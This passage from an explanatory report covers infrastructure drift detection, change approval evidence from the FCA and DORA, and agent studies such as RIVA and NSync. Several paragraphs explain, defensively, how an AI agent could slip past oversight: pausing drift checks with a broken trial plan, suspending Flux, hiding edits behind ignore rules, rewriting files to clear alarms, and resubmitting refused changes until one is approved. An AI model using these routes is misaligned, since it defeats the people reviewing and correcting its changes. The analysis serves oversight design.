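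| 5:38 am | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 1:50 pm | Amazon's virtual server service recovers fully |
| 2:20 pm | AWS counts the disruption as over |
| 22 October | Engineers finish and validate a fix for the flaw |
| 28 October | The fix and the automation are running in every region |

Engineers took some time to find the cause, partly because hundreds of alarms went off at once and they needed 15 minutes to find the relevant one. The plans also had long random identifiers, which made them hard for tired people to tell apart.

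Most of the remaining hours went on knock-on failures. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and it became overloaded when it tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its summary lists these remedies:

- fix the flaw in the Enactors, and add protections against applying incorrect DNS plans, before turning the automation back on;
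- limit how much capacity a network load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail;
- test the recovery of the system that manages physical servers;
- slow incoming work on Amazon's virtual server network when the queue grows too long.

### What carries over to plans that people approve

The Planner and Enactors were ordinary programs, and no AI agent took part in the failure. No person approved the plans, because the Enactors were designed to apply new ones automatically. The outage therefore isn't evidence about how well people review changes or how AI agents behave.

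Some details of the DynamoDB case don't apply to Terraform. With locking on, a second Terraform run can't change the state file while another run is applying a plan, and the serial check would reject an old saved plan. Deleting an old Terraform plan file doesn't remove any servers, whereas deleting a plan in DynamoDB's system deleted the addresses because each plan became a set of live DNS records.

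The danger of checking once and acting later does carry over. The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. A human approval can go out of date in the same way, and it often waits for hours or days. Terraform's serial check shortens the gap, but it also runs only once, before an apply that may take a long time. It doesn't cover changes made through the console or by an agent calling the cloud API directly.

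### Checking at the moment of each write

The case supports a design rule that a program should confirm, as part of each write, that the conditions behind the approval still hold. In the DynamoDB outage, the first Enactor should have confirmed that its plan was still newer before changing the address, and the clean-up should have confirmed that no live address used a plan before deleting that plan.

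A check just before the write still leaves a small gap between the two, so it is safest to make them a single operation. Route 53 already allowed something close to this. Each Enactor's transaction began by deleting its own lock record, and if that record had changed, Route 53 rejected the whole transaction. Engineers could in principle protect a plan's version number in the same way. For the shop, the equivalent instruction would be "make this server medium only if it is still small", which would fail after the manual change to large.

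Terraform users can reduce the risk of applying a change that nobody approved by making a fresh plan just before the apply and comparing it with the approved one. The reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* gives commands for comparing the two as text. In the web server example, the approved plan shows a change from small to medium, and the fresh one shows a change from large to medium. The pipeline could then stop and ask the reviewer again. If the plans match, it could save and apply the fresh one, leaving only a short time for something else to change.

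Strict checks create extra review work in a busy system because approvals keep expiring. Suppose five agents share the shop's state file, and each has an approved plan based on serial 41. The first apply raises the serial to 42 and makes the other four plans stale, even if they concern unrelated resources. If all four agents plan again and a person reviews every new plan, the next apply makes three of those stale, and so on. Five changes then need 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 reviews. For *n* agents the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so ten agents need 55 reviews for ten changes.

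HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time. The five changes then need only five reviews, but the agents have to queue. If each review takes 20 minutes, the fifth agent waits 80 minutes before it can make its plan, not counting apply time. Comparing plans automatically helps more when the agents are working on unrelated resources, because the pipeline can renew an approval whenever the new plan matches the old one. A later section discusses whether reviewers can keep up with the remaining reviews.

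Teams can also make fewer changes at once. According to Kazuya's transcript, Howard's team found that most new DNS plans came from routine capacity and traffic changes that didn't need to happen quickly. One option was a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies, but a fast lane that engineers seldom use might not work when they need it.

Another option is to divide the infrastructure among several state files. HashiCorp advises breaking large configurations into smaller ones that teams can apply independently. If the shop's database and network have separate state files, a network change no longer makes a database plan stale. That saves a review when the changes are unrelated. But if the database depends on the part of the network that changed, Terraform will still accept the old plan, even though the reviewer approved it before the network changed.

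## What do drift alarms catch, and how soon?

Saved plans, locks and serial checks cover only changes that go through Terraform. When an agent changes the shop with a direct API call, the team may first learn of it from a drift alarm. The alarm always comes after the change, so its value depends on which changes it detects and how soon. A team can catch drift by comparing the description with the live system on a schedule, watching the cloud provider's log of API calls, or running a program that keeps restoring the described state.

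### Comparing on a schedule

HCP Terraform's scheduled comparison is part of what HashiCorp's *Health* calls a health assessment:

1. A timer starts the assessment, provided the latest Terraform run succeeded.
2. Terraform reads the live settings of the resources it manages and makes a plan that nobody will apply.
3. If the live settings conflict with the files, HCP Terraform marks the workspace with a warning, notifies the team if it has set up notifications, and proposes changes that would remove the drift.

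An older version of HashiCorp's *Health* gives an interval of about 24 hours between assessments, and a later version gives about 4 hours. If an agent resizes the web server at a random moment, a 24-hour interval delays detection by anywhere from 0 to 24 hours, or 12 on average. With a four-hour interval, the average delay is two hours. By comparison, the PocketOS deletion, described in a later section, took nine seconds.

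A scan can also miss a short-lived change. If an agent opens the database to the internet for a test and closes it 30 minutes later, a daily scan has about a 1 in 48 chance of running in that window. A scan every four hours has a 1 in 8 chance.

Frequent applies can prevent drift assessments from running at all, because HCP Terraform counts the interval from the last apply or the last assessment, whichever is more recent. With a 24-hour interval, a team that applies something every 20 hours never gets an assessment. Starting a run also cancels any assessment in progress. Ordinary plans partly make up for this because they include drift in managed resources, but someone has to notice it in the plan.

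HCP Terraform also pauses assessments if the latest run ends in an error, even if that run was a trial plan nobody intended to apply. Assessments stay paused until a run succeeds, so an agent that leaves a broken trial plan behind can switch off the drift alarm without changing its settings.

The comparison covers only what the files describe. HashiCorp distinguishes configuration drift, which conflicts with the files, from "state drift", which doesn't, and the assessment reports only configuration drift. The shortened backup period from an earlier section would cause no alarm, because the files don't set a backup period.

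CloudFormation has the same gap. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* advises users to write out any setting they want to track, even if they want the default value. Following that advice carries some risk. In the forum thread on encryption cited in an earlier section, CloudFormation tried to replace a database after someone wrote out a default.

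CloudFormation's comparison also leaves out:

- resource types that don't support drift detection;
- nested stacks (a stack is the group of resources that one template describes), unless someone checks them separately;
- passwords and other values that the service never returns;
- the source code of functions on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs;
- the choice of encryption key, because one key can have several names.

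CloudFormation gives the status "IN_SYNC" to a stack that contains only unsupported resources, even though it hasn't compared any of them, so the status doesn't rule out drift.

### Reading the provider's audit log

The second method looks for API calls that make changes. Amazon's CloudTrail service logs API calls whether they come from the web console, the command line or a program. A detection program reads the log, ignores read-only calls and changes made by the approved pipeline, and raises an alarm for the rest.

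A program that reads the log of calls catches much of what a comparison misses. The log shows the call if an agent creates a server that no file describes, and it shows both calls if an agent opens the database and closes it within half an hour. However, the program has to distinguish the agent from the pipeline. If both use the same credentials, a filter that trusts the pipeline will discard the agent's calls too.

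The log also misses many operations on data. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail records management events by default, but not data events. Data events include reading, writing or deleting a file in a storage bucket, and changing an item in a DynamoDB table, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Teams have to turn on this logging for each resource type and pay extra for it. By default, an agent could therefore delete every product photo in the shop's storage without leaving an entry. Deleting rows from the `orders` database over an ordinary database connection doesn't involve a cloud API call, so CloudTrail doesn't record it.

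The log can't reveal drift that nobody caused, either. After a silent provider fault like the one in the earlier RIVA example, the log contains only a normal request to create the server. Finding the missing firewall settings requires a comparison with the live system.

CloudTrail delivers logs in about five minutes on average, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) measured the delay over a week in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells intrusion detection. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox found nothing unusual about the events that arrived hours late.

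In regions where Tracebit had little activity, nearly every event took five minutes to arrive. Cox infers that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer at the first event and delivers everything collected when it runs out, so an isolated call waits the full five minutes. These figures come from one company's accounts and measure only delivery to storage, not the time someone takes to read the resulting alarm.

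### Restoring the description continuously

Flux and Argo CD are tools that keep a cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, in line with files in a Git repository, a shared store that keeps every version of a file. Flux's *Kustomization* describes a cycle that repeats at a chosen interval:

1. Flux fetches the current files from Git.
2. It builds the full description and validates it against the cluster's rules.
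3. It makes a dry run to find differences between the description and the cluster.
4. It applies the description, which overwrites those differences.

In Flux's example, reconciliation runs every ten minutes, so a manual edit lasts five minutes on average before Flux reverts it. The recommended minimum interval is 60 seconds. A new version in Git triggers reconciliation immediately.

If a team turns on pruning, Flux also deletes anything it once applied that is no longer in Git. But it doesn't delete a program that an agent started by hand, because Flux never applied that program. An agent with permission to suspend Flux can stop both detection and correction by suspending it.

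Argo CD's defaults are more cautious. It checks Git every two to three minutes, but only marks a changed application "OutOfSync" unless the team has turned on automatic syncing. Even then, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, an edit to the live cluster doesn't trigger a correction by default. For that, the team must also turn on "self-heal", which by default waits five seconds before syncing again. Depending on these settings, a manual edit might stay in place for months, marked "OutOfSync", or be reversed within seconds.

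Automatic correction can break a working system when the description is wrong. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recounts an outage at Skyscanner, a travel search company, in August 2021. An engineer's edit, meant to have no effect, removed the delimiters that marked a template in a configuration file. The resulting description contained no valid services, and Argo CD always treats the description as correct, so it deleted 478 running services around the world. The website and apps were down for four and a half hours.

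Two programs controlling the same setting can also cause trouble. In Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026), an engineer describes a small cluster with an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of running copies of a program to match demand. The files in Git specified many copies, while demand justified only a few. Every time Flux restored the higher number, the cluster ran out of room and a second autoscaler added a machine. The first autoscaler then removed the extra copies, and the second removed the idle machine. The cycle repeated at every interval and became a serious incident.

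Flux's remedy is a rule that ignores chosen fields, so a team can exempt the number of copies while Flux continues to correct everything else. But an exemption meant for the autoscaler covers anyone who edits that field. If an agent sets the number of copies to one, Flux won't report or reverse the change. A rule that doesn't name particular resources applies to every resource in that part of the description.

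### What each method would catch at the shop

The next table applies when the agent and the pipeline use different credentials, CloudTrail has its default settings, and a tool like Flux reconciles the same resources every ten minutes.

| Change outside the review | Daily comparison | Audit log | Continuous reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent resizes a described server | Reports it at the next scan | Reports it in minutes | Reverses it |
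| An agent creates an undescribed server | Misses it | Reports it in minutes | Leaves it running |
| An agent changes a setting that the files omit | Misses it | Reports it in minutes | Leaves the change in place |
| An agent opens a firewall port for 30 minutes | Catches it 1 time in 48 | Reports both calls | Closes the port within ten minutes |
| A provider fault removes a described firewall rule | Reports it at the next scan | Misses it | Restores the rule |
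| An agent deletes rows from the `orders` table | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

None of the three would detect the loss of the orders themselves, because they examine settings and API calls, not the contents of the database. A team would need to monitor the data separately, for example by raising an alarm when the number of orders falls.

If the agent deletes the whole database, all three methods can detect it. Recovering the orders then depends on backups, which a later section covers, so a fast alarm helps less here than it does against harm that builds up over time, such as an exposed database or a server that is too small for the sale.

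### When most alarms are harmless

Many reported differences are harmless. CloudFormation can report drift when a template specifies 1024 MB and the live resource has 1 GB, which is the same amount. It can also report a service's default values as manual additions. Flux and a certificate manager can overwrite each other's changes to the same field, with one clearing it and the other filling it in.

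Suppose a team receives 200 drift alarms a week, of which 2 matter. At six minutes each, investigating them all takes 20 hours. Someone who dismisses every alarm unread is right 198 times out of 200, which encourages the habit. If the team has time to investigate only 50 alarms and picks them at random, it has a 44% chance of finding at least one that matters and a 6% chance of finding both.

Ignore rules can reduce the number of alarms the team has to review. Suppose they remove 180 of the 198 harmless alarms. The remaining 20 take two hours to review, and one in ten is for a harmful change. But if the rules also hide one of the two harmful changes, the team will miss it every time, however carefully it reads the remaining alarms.

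Published accounts suggest that people learn to dismiss drift warnings. derio-net's *Operating on ArgoCD Drift*, a personal blog post, describes a cluster in which 20 applications, a third of the total, were permanently out of sync. The author had been ignoring this because everything worked.

In a more serious case, Argo CD was deleting the application that managed many of the others at Adevinta, an online classifieds company. The engineer who received the "out-of-sync" alert in the middle of the night didn't think it was critical at first, because slow performance in Argo CD could cause the same alert.

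Some teams turn drift detection off. In *Enable drift detection for cluster HelmRelease*, members of Sylva, an open-source telecoms project, found that Flux kept reporting differences in one package's proxy settings, and disabled drift detection for that package "for the time being". Big Bang, a software platform from the US Department of Defense, turned on Flux's detection for all packages by default, but teams can exempt a package or ignore a field. For some newer packages, the detection only produces warnings until the developers have tested them.

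These accounts suggest that a team should measure what share of its drift alarms matter before counting them as oversight, because people can't intervene if nobody investigates an alarm, however quickly it arrives. The accounts don't establish what that share is in a typical organisation.

### Can an AI agent check for drift?

An agent could investigate more alarms than a person can, but it depends on tools that may return wrong results. If a tool for reading logs returns nothing, the agent has to work out whether the system logged nothing or the tool is broken. Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA for this problem.

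RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifier reads the infrastructure description and picks a property to check, such as whether a server is reachable. A second agent chooses a tool, runs it and adds the result to a shared history. The verifier can't reach a conclusion until the history contains results from a set number, *K*, of different tools. With *K* = 2, it might need both a ping and a test message before deciding that the server is reachable. The idea is that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

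The team tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that runs a small cloud application and introduces faults. In some tasks the agent must decide whether an incident has occurred, and in others it must find where the fault is or what caused it. The baseline was a single agent using ReAct, a common method that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and could take at most 45 steps. The team ran each task five times, with either all tools working or one tool returning an empty answer without an error.

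| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, *K* = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, *K* = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the two broken-tool conditions, the success rate was 27.3% for the single agent and 50.0% for RIVA with *K* = 2. RIVA also finished within 17 steps, while a third of the single agent's runs reached the 45-step limit even with working tools. Requiring a second source of evidence clearly helped, since RIVA with *K* = 1 did no better than the single agent. With *K* = 3, RIVA failed every task because AIOpsLab rarely offered three different ways to check the same thing, and RIVA kept looking for a third until it ran out of steps.

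Oddly, RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones. Chance may explain some of this, and the logs may also have been distracting. The single agent, too, got better at detecting incidents when the log tool was broken, which Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute to its turning to the shorter, clearer metrics. On tasks that involved finding the fault, however, broken tools cut RIVA's success rate from 40% to 20%.

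The benchmark tests how well an agent diagnoses incidents in a running application, not how well it compares Terraform files with a cloud account, so its scores don't estimate how much drift an agent would miss. A current model would probably also do better. Abuzakuk and colleagues consider the benchmark too restrictive and call for one closer to real infrastructure work. The experiment is more useful as a warning that an agent checking for drift shouldn't treat an empty result from a tool as evidence that nothing has changed.

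### Restoring the system or accepting the change

Once a team has confirmed drift, either direction of reconciliation can be harmful, depending on the change.

| Drift | If the team restores the description | If the team accepts the change |
|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer enlarged the web server during the sale | The shop slows down again | The files describe the larger server |
| An agent opened the database to the internet for a test | The database is private again | The files now specify public access, and later applies preserve it |
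| An agent deleted the `orders` database | Terraform creates an empty database | The files no longer mention a database, so no comparison reports it missing |

In all three cases, the drift report shows only that a setting or resource differs from the files. To choose correctly, someone has to find out who made the change, why, and whether the reason still applies. That information is usually in an incident channel or in the engineer's memory.

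Tools often undo drift by default. Terraform, Flux and CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets all restore what the files describe. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, the change sets update every resource in the stack to match the new template, including resources that the template's author didn't edit. Someone who approves a small firewall change could therefore also undo an emergency fix, as with an ordinary Terraform plan.

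### NSync, an agent that accepts every change

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, by researchers at the University of Michigan and Amazon, takes the other direction. It presents NSync, an agent that rewrites Terraform files to match changes made elsewhere. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* describes the process in four steps:

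1. NSync takes the CloudTrail log and removes lookups, failed attempts and irrelevant details.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach. Fixed rules then cancel out changes that didn't last, such as attaching a disk and detaching it again.
3. An agent edits the Terraform files. It uses a drift report, a shortened plan that lists only the resources that differ and where the files define them, and regularly reviews its own edits.
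4. After a success, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

Much of the work is finding the change in the logs. In the biggest test project, each case averaged about 3,700 logged events, and only about 8 of them changed anything.

The researchers built 372 test cases from five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. Most of the changes came from Amazon's instructions for routine operations, such as turning on monitoring for a server. To create drift with a known right answer, the researchers wrote each change as an altered Terraform configuration and deployed it from a separate workspace. NSync received the original files and the log. Its edit counted as correct if a Terraform plan then showed no changes except importing new resources into the state file.

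The baseline agent used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same log, but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

| System | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of three | Text processed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 49% | 71% | 0.69 million tokens |
| NSync without saved lessons | 76% | 95% | 0.40 million tokens |
| Full NSync | 80% | 97% | 0.47 million tokens |

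The drift report made the biggest difference to NSync's scores. On one project, removing the report cut the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%, while removing the self-review cut the score to 81%. Saved lessons usually helped, but on another project they lowered the one-attempt score from 70% to 65%. Many of NSync's remaining failures involved the exact format that Terraform requires for importing a resource.

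The 97% figure allows three attempts, and a single attempt failed in one case out of five. The model is also old, so a current agent would probably make fewer mistakes. A more lasting limitation is that NSync's task treats every change as one that belongs in the files. The researchers leave deciding which changes to reverse for future work. If someone had opened a database to the internet, writing that change into the code would count as a success.

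The ordinary agent sometimes made the opposite assumption. After reading a standard Terraform plan, which proposes to undo any drift, it concluded that applying the old files would solve the problem. The researchers counted this as an error because their test changes were all meant to stay, but it would have been the right answer for the exposed database. The study measures how accurately an agent can record a change and doesn't test how well it can judge whether the change should stay.

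### What changes when an agent makes the choice

An agent's choice can be hard to see in a plan. Suppose an agent opens the shop's database to the internet, a drift alarm goes off, and the same agent updates the files to match. The live system already has the new setting, so the next plan shows "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". The plan looks completely safe, but merging the edit adds public access to the approved configuration and clears the alarm. NSync's evaluation defines success as a plan like this one, with no changes left to make.

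A reviewer therefore needs to see the edit to the files as well as the plan. The pull request should also include the log entry that identifies who changed the live system, and a reason for keeping the change. That reason won't be in the log. NSync infers "intent" from API calls, but this "intent" is only a description of what changed, such as "add two servers", and doesn't show whether anyone had a good reason to add them.

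Agents can also create drift faster than people can make these decisions. Akuity, founded by the creators of Argo CD, sells an agent that suggests a fix for a running program and applies it as a temporary patch once a person approves. Teams can waive the approval for known problems. TFiR's *The Night of the AWS Outage* gives the vendor's own account of a night when the same failure occurred 20 to 25 times across different services. The agent patched each one in about 30 seconds under a "No approval needed" rule.

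People had approved the rule, and waking an engineer 20 times to confirm the same fix would have added little. But if a patch changes a field defined in the Git files, it is drift until someone reverses it or adds it to Git. With self-heal on, Argo CD could undo the repair within seconds. With self-heal off, the team might find more than 20 differences to sort through in the morning, perhaps with help from the agent that made the patches.

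Having different rules for restoring a setting and accepting a change would reduce the risk. An agent could restore a setting by itself if the team has decided in advance that the setting must never change, such as the one that keeps the database private. Accepting a change would always need a person's approval, because it changes the description that later plans and alarms are based on. During an incident, the team could pause automatic restoration for the affected resources and set a time for it to resume, so that an emergency fix isn't undone overnight but doesn't become permanent by default.

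## Do change approvals make production safer?

Companies had people approve production changes long before AI agents proposed them. A regulator and several survey teams have compared approval practices with how often changes fail, which gives some evidence on whether approval catches harmful changes.

### Boards and peer reviewers

The change advisory board at Queen Mary University of London meets every week, according to the university's *Change Advisory Board*. The manager responsible for changes and releases chairs it, and the heads and managers of the affected services attend. The board considers only the larger changes. It helps to assess, prioritise and schedule them, and relies on specialists for technical advice.

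Many organisations based such procedures on ITIL (the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a framework for running computer services that a British government agency developed in the 1980s. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* cites an estimate from ITIL's owner that at least 90% of the Fortune 500 have adopted ITIL. Some organisations took ITIL to mean that every change must go to the board. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* describes this as a common misconception about an earlier version. The current version lets an organisation give the decision to a team or a peer reviewer instead.

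Another reason for boards is separation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) gives the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework for US federal agencies as examples of frameworks with this rule. Organisations can also comply through peer review, in which a teammate approves the author's pull request and the system records who approved it. Puppet and CircleCI report that this often satisfies regulators when the organisation also has automated deployment, access controls and good audit logs.

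Boards and peer reviewers tend to notice different problems. Suppose an engineer at the shop proposes the one-line encryption change from an earlier section. The board sees a request titled "Encrypt customer orders" and approves it for Tuesday night. A colleague who works on the database reads the plan and sees that Terraform will replace the database with an empty one. But the colleague may not know that the finance team needs the database that night to close its accounts, while someone on the board probably does.

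### A million changes at British financial firms

The largest body of evidence comes from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), of how financial firms manage technology changes and what happens when changes fail. The FCA analysed over a million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and also used questionnaires and workshops. The average firm made about 35,000 changes that year, or roughly 95 a day.

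Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives these failure rates, where a failure means that the change led to an incident:

| Type of change | Failure rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% | 13,767 |
| Major changes | 3.8% | About 2,600 |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% | Not given |

Dividing the incidents by the failure rates gives about 68,000 major changes out of 860,000 in total, so the FCA may have calculated the rates from only part of its data. By these figures, major changes made up 8% of all changes and caused 19% of the incidents. About 1.4% of the remaining changes failed.

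Failed changes also tended to cause worse incidents than other problems did. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) quotes the FCA's finding that changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

Change advisory boards (CABs) approved 93% of the major changes they reviewed, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*. At some firms, the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". It suggested that boards might work more like flight control, which directs traffic, than like a safety inspection.

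Most firms nevertheless told the FCA they were confident that they could assess and approve major changes. In *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), Osborne Clarke says that these answers were probably too positive and that boards tend to rubber-stamp changes.

### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

A useless board and a very good one can both have a high approval rate. Suppose firms submit 1,000 major changes. At the FCA's rates, boards refuse 70 and approve 930, and about 35 of the approved changes fail. The boards' value depends on how many of the 70 refused changes would have failed, which nobody knows.

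| Share of refused changes that would have failed | Failures prevented | Sound changes blocked | Failure rate without boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8%, the same as approved changes | 3 | 67 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 7.0% |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | 10.5% |

The FCA's figures are consistent with all three rows. In the first, the boards do no better than picking 70 changes at random, and in the last, they prevent two thirds of all failures.

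The calculation also leaves out proposals that never reached a board. An engineer who expects difficult questions might test a change more carefully, split it up or abandon it. A board that has this effect could approve everything it sees and still prevent many failures, as could a board that sends weak proposals back for more work without formally refusing them. But a 100% approval rate doesn't show that a board prevents failures, because a board that approves requests without reading them would have the same rate.

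A firm could tell these boards apart by recording which proposals people withdrew or amended, and why. It could also occasionally submit a deliberately flawed request, with safeguards to stop anyone from applying it, and see whether the board notices.

The high failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards are useless either. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* quotes the FCA as saying that firms decided for themselves which changes were "major", and they presumably chose the ones they thought were risky. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that people at the FCA's workshops attributed the failures to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them up. To measure boards' effect, the FCA would have needed to compare similar major changes with and without board review.

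Emergency changes offer a rough version of that comparison, because firms often make them without the usual checks. They failed slightly less often than the average change, which could mean the missing checks added little. But the FCA suggested other explanations. Staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency. They also might not record a failed repair as a new incident, since one is often already open.

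### What DORA's surveys found

The best-known evidence against change approval boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme. DORA surveys technology workers about how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. It then looks for practices that are associated with good or bad results.

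DORA sorted the almost 1,000 respondents to its 2019 survey into four performance groups. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required a board or a senior manager outside the team to approve significant changes. DORA also tested whether more formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate, and found no evidence that it was.

DORA's explanation is that slow approvals encourage people to save work and release it in large batches, which are more likely to cause trouble. The 2019 data supported this. If the shop's board meets every two weeks, for example, ten small edits might reach production on the same night. If the shop then breaks, engineers have to work out which edit caused it.

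Earlier surveys by some of the same researchers had similar results. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), based on more than 9,200 responses, found that external approval made delivery much slower and had a negligible effect on failed changes. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compared four approaches. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, summarises the results:

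| Who approves changes | Link with delivery performance |
|---|---|
| An outside manager or board approves every change | Worse |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | No significant link |
| Peers review changes | Better |
| Nobody has to approve changes | Better |

*Accelerate* concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*. This conclusion is about delivery as a whole. The passage links external approval to slower delivery and recovery, but reports no correlation with the share of changes that fail.

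### How much the surveys can show

DORA's 2019 survey was too coarse to detect the differences that the FCA measured. The lowest of its six failure-rate bands ran from 0 to 15%, which includes both of the FCA's rates, 1.6% and 3.8%. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9%, the bank's engineers would still give the same answer.

Approval may have had no effect on failures, but the 2014 Puppet Labs survey is weak evidence of that, because it found that the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing. Puppet Labs also left the failure rate out of its overall measure of performance because the rate didn't correlate significantly with the other measures.

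Poor performance could also lead organisations to set up approval boards. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding more approvals. A survey taken at a single moment would find boards and poor performance together even if the failures came first. A bank might also have a board because its mistakes are unusually costly. DORA checked for effects of industry and company size, but these only partly indicate how risky a particular system is.

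The respondents may not represent the industry either. DORA recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, where many people already prefer lighter approval.

Puppet and CircleCI, which sell automation tools, surveyed more than 2,400 people in 2020 and reported that companies with heavy formal approval were nine times as likely to have an inefficient process. This is partly true by definition, because their efficiency score rewarded companies for requiring only one approval and having short waiting periods. Their measure of success is also hard to interpret, because it combined the failure rate with how often a company released changes. A company that rarely released changes could score badly even if those changes rarely failed.

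In that survey, the group of companies with the most formal approval also had a lot of automation. It scored poorly on both success and efficiency, yet its employees had the most faith in their process. They also said that rubber-stamping was common and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. Some changes therefore skipped review and others were approved without being understood, and managers who asked employees whether the process worked would probably not have discovered either problem.

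### Forrester's case for managing change

Forrester, a technology research firm, argues that these surveys don't justify abandoning change management. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management had one of the strongest links with system availability in the firm's own research. It also points out that the DORA research compared centralised with decentralised approval, and didn't test whether an organisation needs a change process at all.

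Forrester's result has its own weakness. If respondents judged whether their process was effective, people whose systems rarely went down may have credited the process. But Forrester agrees with DORA on boards, finding no correlation between sending every change to a board and availability, business results or the failure rate.

The two positions are compatible because change management includes much more than a board's approval. A team can record every change, warn the people it affects, test it and prepare a way to undo it without a board. These steps may reduce harm even if the board's decision adds nothing.

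### Which features of approval have support

The most consistent evidence favors small changes. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, and DORA's account of large batches supports this. However, Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change*, note that the firms with frequent releases also used more cloud services and less old technology, so release size may not fully explain their higher success rates.

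Success rates per change can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a team splits a major change with a 3.8% chance of failure into ten parts, each with a 0.5% chance. The failure rate per change falls by about 87%, but if the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%. The team still gains if each failure is smaller and easier to trace and undo, which is likely when each part changes only one thing.

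There is also a good case for reviewers who know the system. Peer review was among the top five predictors of performance in 2014, although the performance measure excluded failures. The practical argument is stronger, because a plan is hard to judge without understanding the implications of the change, and DORA's current guidance warns that people far removed from a change might not understand them.

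Some evidence also supports automated tests. Firms in the FCA's sample that used automation and released changes frequently had higher success rates, and the FCA thought heavy reliance on manual review contributed to failures. Automated tests don't become less thorough over a long day, but they check only what someone thought to include. In the 2020 survey, incomplete tests were the most common obstacle to automating change management. DORA suggests combining peer review with automatic limits, such as a check that blocks a change if it would raise computing costs above a threshold. The shop could similarly block any plan that deletes a database, even if a colleague has approved it.

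These features leave the board with a smaller job. The FCA found that the most consistent threat to a technology project was its dependence on other projects, and a reviewer who knows one system well can easily miss a conflict with another. Under DORA's guidance, boards keep teams informed, coordinate their work and settle business trade-offs. This role is close to the flight control role that the FCA described, and is not a technical review of each change.

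### When the author is an agent

All these data concern changes that people proposed. They may not carry over to agents, because some benefits of review come from its effect on the author. An engineer who has to defend a change to colleagues has a reason to prepare well and drop doubtful ideas. An agent may have no such reason unless its developers or users give it one, so more bad proposals could reach the reviewer. Later sections cover DORA's findings on AI and stability and Amazon's 2026 approval rules.

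Two agents with separate accounts can satisfy a separation-of-duties rule that a change's author and approver must differ. But if both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake about what a database setting does.

Agents can also resubmit a refused change with little effort. Suppose a reviewer catches a harmful change 90% of the time, and the agent rewords and resubmits it after each refusal. If each review is independent, the chance that the reviewer approves the change within five attempts is 41%. The log would contain mostly refusals, which could make the review look strict. To keep these retries from succeeding, the team would need to link repeated proposals and send them to someone who can see the earlier refusals.

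## Would a plan have exposed the changes behind recent large outages?

Failure rates show only how often changes go wrong. To learn what a reviewer would have had to notice to stop them, this section looks at eight large outages from 2021 to 2026. For each, the operator or a regulator has published an account of what changed and which checks the change passed. None is known to have involved an AI agent, but an agent proposing the same changes would have given its reviewer the same information.

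Many of these changes did not go through a tool like Terraform, so to compare them we assume that each operator had a preview listing every resource and setting about to change, with old and new values. Like a Terraform plan, this preview wouldn't run the software that reads those settings, so it couldn't show whether the new values would cause a crash.

### Rogers: how a dangerous change came to be rated low-risk

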